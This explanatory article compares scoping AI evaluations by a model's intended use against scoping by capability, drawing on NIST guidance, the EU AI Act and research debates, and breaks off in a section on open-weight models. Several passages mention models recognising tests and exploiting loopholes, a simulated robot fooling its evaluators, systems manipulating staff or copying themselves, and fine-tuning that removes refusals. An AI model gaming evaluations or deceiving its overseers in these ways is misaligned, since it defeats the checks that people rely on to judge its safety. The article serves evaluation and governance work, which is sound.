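# When Deployment Context Is a Poor Guide to Which AI Model Risks Matter

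## How intended use sets the scope of an evaluation

An evaluation of an AI model is a planned test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or what harm using it could cause. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, and governments, outside researchers and corporate customers run others afterwards. The results influence whether the developer releases the model and with what safeguards.

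Many evaluations start from the model's intended use (also called its intended purpose), meaning what the maker says the product is for, including its users and setting. An evaluator who knows that a program will score loan applications can test whether it scores them accurately and fairly, and can ignore nearly everything else. But people also retrain AI models, connect them to other software and give them jobs that no product description mentions, and a test plan based on the intended use can miss the effects of these changes. Testing the model without any setting can raise an alarm over something that would not happen in practice, or overlook a harm that arises only from how people interact with a product.

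### Models, systems and what people do to them

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output, such as an answer. The European Union's AI Act regulates models without defining the word, as Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. A system is what people actually use, and it combines one or more models with the parts that make them usable. The law firm Freshfields gives a user interface as an example of these parts. The deployment context is broader still and includes the model's users, instructions, tools, safeguards and surroundings.

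General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many products. A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and change the model, and it is called an open-weight model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so it can work through a long job by itself as an agent. Repurposing means using a model for a task other than the one its maker built it for, with or without changes to the model. Evaluators use "capability" to mean what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to perform, which is often much more than it does for a casual user.

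### Why an evaluator has to choose

Choosing tests for older, narrower software was fairly easy. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, a January 2024 Brookings commentary, uses a lending model as its standard example. The model takes inputs in a fixed form and predicts only whether an applicant will repay. Nobody would use it to give medical advice or draft emails. Researchers had made rapid progress on testing such models for bias because they knew what the models were for.

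That knowledge is missing for general-purpose models. The commentary lists several uses within hiring alone: an employer rating applications, an employer condensing interviewers' notes, a candidate writing a cover letter and a former boss writing a reference. Each can go wrong in its own ways. No budget could cover testing all such uses across every occupation, language and kind of user, and every way of fine-tuning or scaffolding the model. The research institute Ai2, in *Resources for Model Evaluation Capabilities*, concedes that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) cannot examine so many tasks and risks systematically. It advises developers to settle the original intentions for a model and fit the evaluations to them. This is sensible for a developer with clear intentions, but Ai2 itself starts from the premise that many of these models are released with poorly specified uses.

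The problem is worse because most tests have to be run before release, which limits the time for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models tell tests from real use more often than they used to, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Evaluators therefore choose a small sample of the possible tests, and some of those tests will mislead them. There are two main ways to choose the sample.

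### Scoping by use

Scoping by use means listing the intended uses and what could go wrong in them, then choosing which risks to test from that list. Suppose an online household goods shop wants an assistant on its website. The shop rents access to a general-purpose model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the order database and lets it pay refunds of up to 50 euros.

The evaluator first states the purpose, which is to answer customers' questions about products, deliveries and returns, in English and Spanish, and to settle small refunds. The evaluator then lists the users and settings. Some customers are in a hurry, some are angry, and some are teenagers. They type on phones, often at night, when no staff are there to take over.

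The evaluator uses that list to work out what could go wrong. The assistant might invent a returns policy that the shop has to honour. It might show one customer another's address, or serve Spanish speakers worse than English speakers. It might tell someone that two cleaning products are safe to mix when they are not. The evaluator chooses tests only after identifying these failures. One test might be to give the finished system, with its instructions and database in place, several hundred old customer queries with known right answers.

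A careful evaluator also accounts for predictable misuse. Some customers will try to talk the assistant into a refund they are not owed, and others will use it as a free chatbot to do their homework. So the evaluator adds a test of whether the assistant sticks to the shop's business.

### Scoping by capability

Scoping by capability means choosing which risks to test by asking what anyone could do with the model, regardless of its intended use. The evaluator starts with a list of severe harms, such as a cyberattack on a hospital or a novice's attempt to make a biological weapon, and identifies the abilities each would require. For the cyberattack, the model would have to find a flaw in software, write code that exploits it, and move through a network without setting off alarms. The evaluator then tests the model for each ability.

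The evaluator runs these tests under strong elicitation, which means working hard to bring out the model's best performance. This may include fine-tuning the model so that it stops refusing, giving it good scaffolding, and allowing it many attempts. A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator did not try hard enough to find it. For this reason, METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, calls for state-of-the-art elicitation in its outline for developers' safety frameworks (METR, 2025). The outline also calls for open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted.

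To judge how much danger a positive result indicates, the evaluator needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other means. The list of severe harms is a guess, like the list of intended uses, so evaluators will not test for a dangerous ability if nobody has thought of the harm it could cause.

### The two test plans side by side

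For the shop's assistant and the model underneath it, the plans come out almost entirely different.

| Test | In the plan by use? | In the plan by capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assistant state the returns policy correctly? | Yes | No |
| Does it reveal one customer's address to another? | Yes | No |
| Is it as accurate in Spanish as in English? | Yes | No |
| Can a customer talk it into a refund the shop does not owe? | Yes, as foreseeable misuse | No |
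| Does it keep to the shop's business? | Yes, as foreseeable misuse | No |
| Can the model, with tools and many attempts, break into a practice network? | No | Yes |
| Can it guide a novice through the hard steps of making a biological weapon? | No | Yes |
| What can it do once someone has trained away its refusals? | No | Yes |

Testing whether the assistant keeps to the shop's business does not show what the model is able to do. If a customer asks for attack code and the assistant politely refuses, the evaluator learns that a safeguard held on that occasion, but not whether the model could have written the code.

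The omissions in the plan by use are reasonable from where the shop stands. It did not train the model, it cannot retrain it, and a would-be attacker has easier ways to reach the same model than through a returns desk. The plan by capability leaves out the shop's daily troubles for a similar reason, since none of them would make a list of severe harms. Its results also belong to the model and hold for every product that runs on it, so the developer can produce them once. The tests by use need repeating for each product. Hence the two methods could simply divide the work between developer and shop, provided that somebody does each half. (Which half deserves more weight is a matter of dispute, and the dispute is about where the risk lies.)

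### Where scoping by use comes from

Scoping by use is much older than AI. Product safety law, including the law on medical devices, has long relied on a product's stated purpose. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, an article from the legal news service MLex, describes the concept as typical of such legislation and an odd fit for general-purpose systems. Quality engineering also ties validation to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts the definition in the international standard ISO 9000, which describes validation as confirmation that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application", so a product with no specific use cannot be validated under that definition.

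The idea entered machine learning formally in 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. In its "intended use" field, the developer lists the model's intended uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope. Their worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity. Each had one task, so a developer could fill in the field in a few lines.

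NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, turned the idea into a procedure with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the "map" function, an organisation establishes the context by documenting the system's intended purposes, types of user, operating settings and likely effects on people, then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. In the "measure" function, it chooses metrics for the risks identified during mapping, starting with the most significant, and demonstrates performance in conditions similar to deployment. It also records the risks it will not or cannot measure.

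The order matters because a risk that nobody mapped gets no metric and does not enter the record of unmeasured risks either. NIST's staff partly anticipated this problem. Their companion guidance, *Map*, warns organisations to expect people to reuse, repurpose and perhaps misuse widely deployed tools "regardless of intentions". It advises reviewing "off-label" uses, a term from medicine for using an approved product for a purpose or group that its approval does not cover. It also suggests that an organisation might decide against a system altogether if its risks are prohibitively difficult to map. Taken literally, that would count against most general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses. NIST is now revising the framework.

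### Both methods in one law: the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. The Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the resulting Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

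For AI systems, the scope of an evaluation depends almost entirely on intended purpose. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation all count as evidence of the purpose, so an advertisement can widen it. The same article defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so its other abilities, however alarming, don't count as performance in the legal sense.

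Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". *Recital 65* narrows this to what can be expected from "readily predictable human behaviour", given the particular system and how people use it. Recitals explain a law without adding duties to it. This one adds that providers should not have to give a system extra training to deal with such misuse, though it encourages them to consider doing so. A shopper who tries to get an undeserved refund clearly falls within the definition. Someone who spends a week fine-tuning a downloaded model to attack a power company probably does not, at least for the shop.

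These definitions matter most in the rules for high-risk systems, which the Act identifies largely by their purpose, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. *Article 9* of the Commission's text makes scoping by use a legal requirement. The provider must identify the risks that arise when people use the system as intended, then estimate those risks along with the risks from foreseeable misuse, and later add any that monitoring after the sale reveals. It must also test the system against thresholds that suit the intended purpose. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. The shop left cyberweapons out of its plan for more or less the same reason.

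White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse for relying on an intended purpose without settling whether the provider, the deployer or someone else determines that purpose. Article 3 answers much of this criticism by defining intended purpose as the use the provider intends. A harder problem arises when the provider has no specific use in mind. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, notes that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems, and therefore their risk class, can be harder to identify.

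Under *Article 25* of the Act, in the Commission's amended text, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. If the shop's manager starts using the customer assistant to sort job applications, the shop takes on the legal obligations of a company that makes a CV-sorting tool. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* works through the same case with Microsoft's Copilot and quotes a lawyer who calls the rule a "massive time bomb" because firms could become providers without noticing.

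The original provider must help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly prohibited anyone from turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore shift responsibility without changing what the system can do.

The Act defines general-purpose models separately, by their generality and their competence at a wide range of tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and not by their intended purpose. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with effects large enough to spread across the Union. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute copy) requires providers of these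 models to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing in which people try to make the model misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can comply, and the process in its safety chapter is close to scoping by capability. The company lists risks that could stem from the model and adds a fixed set that every signatory must examine. It writes scenarios for each, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable, all before the model goes on the market.

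Context still matters under the code. A company's assessment should cover the software that others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs, as far as the company can reasonably foresee them. The company must also monitor what happens after release. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters wrote that they had assumed these requirements would apply to 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

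Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into either half of the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a model provider itself only in exceptional cases. The working test, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses, is whether the modification took a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning needs far less, so someone could change a model's behaviour a great deal and still be well below the threshold. A proposal in the same series for the Commission as Burden and colleagues' study would instead judge modified models by how their behaviour has changed.

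### Which duties apply in December 2026

In 2026, lawmakers moved several of the Act's dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below are current as of early December 2026.

| Duty | What sets its scope | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on listed practices, such as social scoring | Use | Eight in effect since February 2025, a ninth since December 2026 |
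| Transparency, for chatbots and generated content | Use | In effect since 2 August 2026, with a delay to 2 December 2026 for some older systems |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Generality and capability | In effect since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV sorting | Use | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Use | From 2 August 2028 |

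The third row has one exception. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The high-risk rules are delayed partly because the technical standards behind them are late. European Parliament Research counted one standard published by October 2026, on quality management, with the rest still in preparation.

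Article 9's risk management requirements, the Act's fullest version of scoping by use, have been enacted but do not bind anyone yet, while regulators can already enforce the duties that follow from capability. The household-goods shop must make sure its customers know they are talking to a machine. The Act does not require the shop to test whether the assistant gets the returns policy right, and it won't in 2027 either, because customer service is not on the high-risk list. If the underlying model is among the most advanced, its developer must already evaluate it for systemic risks that have nothing to do with shops.

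## Arguments over whether risk lies in the model or in its setting

Since 2023, people who design and criticise AI evaluations have argued over whether the danger in a general-purpose model comes mainly from the model or from the setting in which it is used. Evaluators should focus on particular products and their users if it comes mainly from the setting, and on what the model can do for any user if it comes mainly from the model. Few writers hold either position without qualification, and some are arguing about how to reduce a risk, which doesn't settle how to look for it.

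### The phishing email

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, in March 2024. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends a message that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. In their small tests, language models used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to individuals. But the text of a phishing email is ordinary, such as a mention of an urgent deadline and a request to click. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the fraudster never has to show the model. A developer therefore couldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails without stopping it from writing emails altogether.

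Narayanan and Kapoor extend the reasoning to weapons and propaganda. They write that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that a would-be bioterrorist struggles more with obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most of the questions such a person asks would be ordinary questions about biology. Trials with novices have since found that capable models help them less than many people expected. A propagandist can have a truthful model summarise real news and then add the misleading framing himself. This may work better than lying. The essay cites research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

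Asking users to explain their purpose doesn't help much, because they can lie. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes that attackers already invent context in the chat, and argues that developers can add outside information to the filters around a model more easily than to the model itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mostly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's history, which may include hundreds of queries, and so judge intent far better than the model can from a single query.

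They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, taking existing defences into account. A larger group that included both of them had done this for open-weight models. It found that the marginal risk was low for the automated search for software flaws and substantial for non-consensual sexual images. The finding on software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and can't be applied to those of late 2026.

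Google's safety framework, which is built on capabilities, has since incorporated marginal risk. In passages reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it lets assessors consider whether another company's public model has reached the same dangerous capability level with weaker safeguards. If so, releasing Google's model is less likely to add much risk. This reasoning is fair for a single release, but if every developer uses it, the least careful one sets the baseline for the rest, and total risk can keep rising while each release adds only a little.

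The essay allows exceptions to the claim in its title. Some output, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so training the model to refuse is important. Memorised copyrighted text is another exception. The authors first included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. A developer can still have the model refuse all nudes, since users would lose much less than if it refused to write emails. The authors also limit their claim mainly to misuse. They think it holds less strongly for accidents and bias, and they accept that studying the model makes sense when the concern is wrong answers to legal or medical questions.

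### Where to intervene and what to evaluate

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made important points but objected to its blanket claim. In his view, developers can sometimes improve safety by changing the model, and sometimes it is better to change the system or the setting. Choosing among these takes skill, and ruling one out in advance doesn't help.

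O'Keefe's thesis is about where to intervene, and the two sides are close on that question. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse is not useless, and had named cases where it is the right remedy. They still disagree with O'Keefe about how often it is. His thesis doesn't settle what to evaluate, because someone could agree that refusal training is worthwhile and still want to test it only inside finished products.

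Narayanan and Kapoor think red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, should give early warning of what attackers could achieve with the best models. Their example is a complete attack in which the model scans social media profiles, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, copies out the data and hides the traces. An evaluator who follows this advice builds the strongest attack tool possible and ignores what the product is for, which in effect scopes the evaluation by capability, something a reader would not expect from their title. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have outsiders do this work, because a developer who finds an attack it can't prevent must either hold the model back or admit to releasing it anyway, so it has an incentive not to look.

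The context that matters in the essay is the attacker's, such as the page a phishing link leads to or the laboratory where someone would use the answer to a biology question. It is hardly ever the context the model's maker intended. The argument therefore doesn't support testing only a company's listed uses, since no company lists phishing as an intended use. The later arguments for context need the same careful reading, because advice to study a model's setting may cover more than the setting its maker intended.

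### The case for testing capability

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, objected to governance plans based only on how risky each application is, such as the draft AI Act with its "high-risk" list. They argued that a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities could pose risks even where its use seems harmless. A model that handles returns for a household goods shop may still be able to write attack code. Such abilities can appear during training without developers aiming for them, and people sometimes discover them only months after release, as they did when they found that GPT-3 performed much better if prompted to reason step by step.

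"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes, calls for evaluators to establish whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it tends to. It defines extreme harm as roughly tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and copying itself to other computers. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own.

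This assumption removes the need to forecast how every future user will behave, but the result describes a worst case and includes no estimate of how likely that case is.

Shevlane and colleagues did consider the setting. They called for testing each model with and without the tools and filters that a product adds, and for monitoring it after release, since users find applications that nobody anticipated. They listed factors outside the AI system as the first limitation of their method. For example, a model might later use newer models as tools, or society might prove less resilient than expected. They left out risks that depend especially heavily on social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about those risks.

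In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) made a more radical objection to scoping by use. A faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road, so inspectors can wait to check the finished car. Many proposals for AI follow the same sequence, in which the developer builds a system, someone tests it, and the developer then either reworks it or releases it to customers. Korzekwa thinks this sequence fails for advanced AI because a system's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards, and because the system can do damage before anyone deploys it.

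He gives two small examples of misleading tests. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that the people scoring it thought it had succeeded. In another experiment, a researcher removed simulated organisms that reproduced too fast in a test environment, and the population evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. He also worries that a capable system could cause harm before deployment by exploiting a flaw in its own computer or manipulating a member of staff.

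If harm can begin during development, evaluators cannot scope risks by use, because the model does not yet have customers, instructions or a product description. They can ask only what the model is able to do. The problem of misleading tests is different because it affects capability tests just as much. Korzekwa does not claim to have a replacement for use-based rules. He says that he is no expert on product safety and that such rules may well be useful alongside others.

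*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalises the testing problem. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input has some feature, and that this feature appears in at most a small fraction ε of test inputs but is common in real use. A clean test record is then little evidence that the model will behave well in real use. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 tests has roughly a 90% chance of never including the feature. The paper is about models that recognise when they are being tested, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that ability. The same problem arises when a test set covers only intended uses and so omits a kind of request that only attackers make.

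### What a test result can prove

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that tests give lower bounds on a model's capability and never upper bounds, which matters to everyone in this dispute. A model that completes a task in a test can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that this attempt did not succeed.

One example involves buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data past the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of those in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When a project called Naptime put the same model, unaltered, inside better scaffolding, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

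This is a problem for scoping by capability. An evaluator who stopped at 5% would have called the model weak, and assuming misuse offers no protection if the evaluator has misjudged what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think tests could still establish that a model does not add to the risk of misuse, but only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what it can do. That condition is demanding, though evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, attackers have almost the same advantages. The problem is worse for a model acting on its own aims, since it might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

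The same figures weaken the case for scoping by use more than the case for scoping by capability, even though scaffolding is part of the setting and made all the difference to the results. The shop tests its assistant with its own scaffolding, which was never meant to bring out hacking skill, so the test gives a very low lower bound on that skill. An attacker will choose other scaffolding, and the shop can't assume that a good result in the intended setting will hold in settings other people choose.

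### The later case for context

By 2026 the argument that risk lies in a model's setting covered much more than phishing, and lawyers, safety engineers and people who build AI products had each added to it.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make the legal version of this argument in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Tools that rank job applicants and tools that score borrowers raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover both. The uses of a general-purpose model share no such set of concerns, so a single rule for the model must leave out the details that make each use worrying and rely on technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. A threshold on computing power misses a misinformation bot trained with little of it and may catch a harmless climate model. Such a threshold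 also invites evasion, as happened when the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA and seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, which may be no safer.

Wang and colleagues also criticise evaluations of the model alone. These fall into what Selbst and others had earlier called the framing trap, in which the evaluator considers only the software and leaves out the people and institutions that determine what it does. Wang and colleagues add that benchmark tasks often don't resemble the tasks people use the models for.

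Their argument is stronger against crude proxies, such as a count of arithmetic operations, than against capability tests. A good test can provide some evidence of whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, but the count provides none. They also accept rules aimed at the technology itself if rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rules would do more good than harm. Their leading candidate for such rules is catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic, because a remedy after the event may come too late.

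Their advice also contains a tension, because they tell regulators to look to the deployment context and intended use, yet observe that the developer of a general-purpose model will find many eventual uses hard or impossible to foresee. They partly resolve this with the idea of a risk chain. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from a malicious intention to a design, to a live organism, and then to growing, testing and releasing it. At each stage, the regulator asks what currently stops people and whether AI weakens that obstacle. This method studies context closely, but it starts with someone who means harm, and product descriptions don't mention such people.

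The safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the study of a general model "upstream" safety and the study of a finished product in its setting "downstream" safety. They point out that the same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in different places. In a care home, it must limit the force it applies to frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, maintenance staff must be able to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

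Engineers have tried analysing parts without knowing what product they will go into, and a standard for cars provides for this. One of the paper's three authors advised on an electric motor that might be fitted at every wheel, on one axle, or in some mix of both. The team found it harder to allow for every arrangement than to analyse one actual design, and a general-purpose model can be used in far more ways than a motor can be arranged. The paper also compares jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, with typical engineering failures. Jailbreaks succeeded in tens of percent of attempts in some tests, while a safety-critical machine might have a target of one unsafe failure in a million hours. Whether that gap is alarming depends on what the model is used for.

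McDermid and colleagues still see a role for testing the model alone. In aviation, engineers analyse certain events separately because their effects cut across the whole aircraft. If an engine bursts, for example, the debris can sever power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. Engineers call these events "particular risks", and McDermid and colleagues put the dangerous capabilities that AI developers list in the same category. They would have a maritime regulator assess a voyage-planning tool built on a general model, and a national AI regulator deal with the particular risks and with people who use general models directly. The use would still determine which risks to assess in the ship's software, but nobody would rely on it to choose the risks to assess in a model that anyone can download.

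Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the case for context as an equation, B = f(M, S, C). Behaviour in deployment (B) depends on the model's weights (M), the scaffolding (S) and the context (C), which covers users, tasks and oversight. They imagine two clinical assistants built on the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, the first answers directly, while the second has scaffolding that makes it ask about the patient's history, other medicines and allergies before committing to an answer. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two products, because the difference is in the scaffolding.

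They support this with an audit of 16 benchmarks, each scored by two trained coders. None of the benchmarks measured whether a model's answer helps the user check it, and only one even partly covered whether users can steer how the model works. They then ran an experiment with three models, four kinds of scaffolding and 180 transcripts. Scaffolding designed to help users verify answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every kind of scaffolding.

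That result partly supports both sides. Scaffolding greatly changed one model, so a score for the bare model would have been misleading. It had no detectable effect on another, so a company that swaps the model underneath its product can't assume its old results still hold. The study used only about 15 transcripts for each pairing, and it measured everyday helpfulness, so it has no bearing on whether any of the three models could help an attacker. Other work gives more weight to the setting. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) found that for small firms running AI agents, the choice of model mattered far less than how the firm had configured it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) faults tests of capability and behaviour for leaving out who the user is.

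*The Illusion of Evaluation*, by Palia, Gully and Brooks at Microsoft (2026), deals with products that act for their users. It draws on practice and offers no new data, but its examples are hard to dismiss. Software that writes up medical consultations may produce fluent notes that omit a "not". A security assistant may summarise its scans accurately when some of the most important machines were never scanned. A customer service agent may say it has issued a refund when no money has moved, which the evaluator has to check in the ledger. Tests of the model's text alone would catch none of these failures. Conversely, a product's access controls can make a model's failure harmless.

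Palia and colleagues insist on separating the discovery of a failure from its prevalence. A red team can prove that a failure is possible, but its success rate is not an estimate of how often users will encounter that failure. They don't require such an estimate in every case, and say that one verified instance of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access.

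### Risk as a sum over contexts

The lawyers, the engineers and the Microsoft researchers thus all make room for severe harms, and simple arithmetic shows why. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites, treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A general-purpose model runs in many contexts at once, so its total risk is a sum:

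total risk = sum over all contexts of (share of use) × (chance of harm) × (severity)

In a hypothetical example, 98% of a model's sessions are intended uses, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 1. The other 2% are unintended uses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm of severity 50. Over a million sessions, the expected harm is 980,000 × 1/100,000 × 1 = 9.8 units from intended uses and 20,000 × 1/1,000 × 50 = 1,000 units from unintended uses. An evaluator who tests only the intended uses would miss about 99% of the expected harm despite covering 98% of sessions.

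The conclusion depends entirely on the inputs, as these variations show.

| Invented case, per million sessions | Harm from intended use | Harm from unintended use | Unintended share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case above | 9.8 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Unintended sessions have the same chance and severity as intended ones | 9.8 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Outside defences stop 999 of every 1,000 unintended harms | 9.8 | 1 | 9% |
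| Only 1 session in 10,000 is unintended | 10 | 5 | 33% |

Most of the dispute is about terms in this sum. Email filters and controls on laboratory supplies lower the chance of harm, and if they work as well as in the third row, scoping by use does tolerably well. Under "assume misuse", evaluators ignore the share of use and the likelihood of misuse, and consider only whether the model's abilities could cause extremely severe harm. They catch the danger in the first row but overstate it in the third. A calculation of marginal risk uses the same terms but subtracts the harm people would have done without the model. Because evaluators measure only a lower bound on capability, their estimates of the chance of harm may be too low.

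Sampling real sessions would be a slow way to estimate these numbers. In the first row, a million sessions contain about 30 harmful events, 20 of them from unintended use, so a random sample of 1,000 sessions has only about a 3% chance of containing any harmful event. The sum also puts every harm on a single scale, which is questionable when the harms range from a late parcel to an epidemic. It is useful for seeing which quantities matter, but it is not a forecast.

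### When scoping by use should fail

Scoping by use fails when the contexts missing from the evaluator's list carry much of the total. Dividing one part of the sum by the other gives

unlisted risk ÷ listed risk = (ratio of shares) × (ratio of chances) × (ratio of severities)

In the first invented case, if none of the unintended use is on the list, this comes to 1/49 × 100 × 50, or about 102. Four conditions should raise the ratio or worsen its effects, though each of these claims is a hypothesis that evidence could count against.

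1. The model's abilities are wider than its purpose. A lending model predicts repayment whoever runs it, so the chance of serious harm in an unlisted context is close to zero. The wider the gap between what a model can do and what its maker says it is for, the more of the serious harm should come from contexts nobody listed. Records showing that people mostly keep general-purpose models to their stated purposes would weaken this hypothesis only if the rare exceptions also proved mild.

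2. Outsiders can change the context. An evaluator's figures hold for a setting that the deployer controls. When other people can retrain the model, strip out its filters or connect it to new tools, the share of unlisted use and the chance of harm can both rise after the test is over. If this is right, cheap changes by outsiders should bring out behaviour that tests in the intended setting never showed. If such changes turn out to be expensive, or to make little difference, the hypothesis is wrong.

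3. The possible harms are severe and rare. Severity multiplies everything else, and rarity keeps the problem out of sight. A shop notices within days that its assistant misstates the returns policy, but a harm that occurs once in several years gives no such warning. Scoping by use should therefore do well on frequent, mild failures and badly on rare, grave ones. Strong defences outside the model could defeat the prediction by keeping the chance of grave harm very low.

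4. The developer cannot undo the release. Harm accumulates until someone stops it. If a company that hosts its model notices an unlisted use after one month and blocks it, the damage is one month's worth. If people have downloaded the weights and go on using them in the same way for three years, it is 36 times as much. Shevlane and colleagues recommend widening access in stages as evidence of safety builds up, which works only if the developer can also step back. The hypothesis would fail if people soon abandoned old weights for newer and safer models, or if mistakes with hosted models proved just as hard to correct.

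Because the terms multiply, the conditions should compound, and the last three should matter little without the first. Intended use should be a good guide to the risks of a bank's lending model, even if someone publishes its weights. A general-purpose model that only its developer can run should be harder to judge this way, and an open-weight model with dangerous abilities should be the hardest.

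## Experiments that alter the model: fine-tuning, open weights and repurposing

To test whether changes by outsiders defeat scoping by use, researchers can alter a finished model as an attacker might and measure the difference. In the fullest experiment of this kind, retraining removed a model's refusals almost completely. It added much less new ability, and hardly any for hacking.

### One release, many models

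A company that hosts its own model knows roughly what setting the model runs in, because the company writes the instructions, runs the filters and can close accounts. It gives up all of this when it publishes the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can then switch off any filter that comes with the model, and can fine-tune the model to drop its refusals or learn something harmful. They add that nobody can monitor these users centrally and that the developer can't take the model back. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that an updated version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people have downloaded more than 3 million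 times a month from one website.

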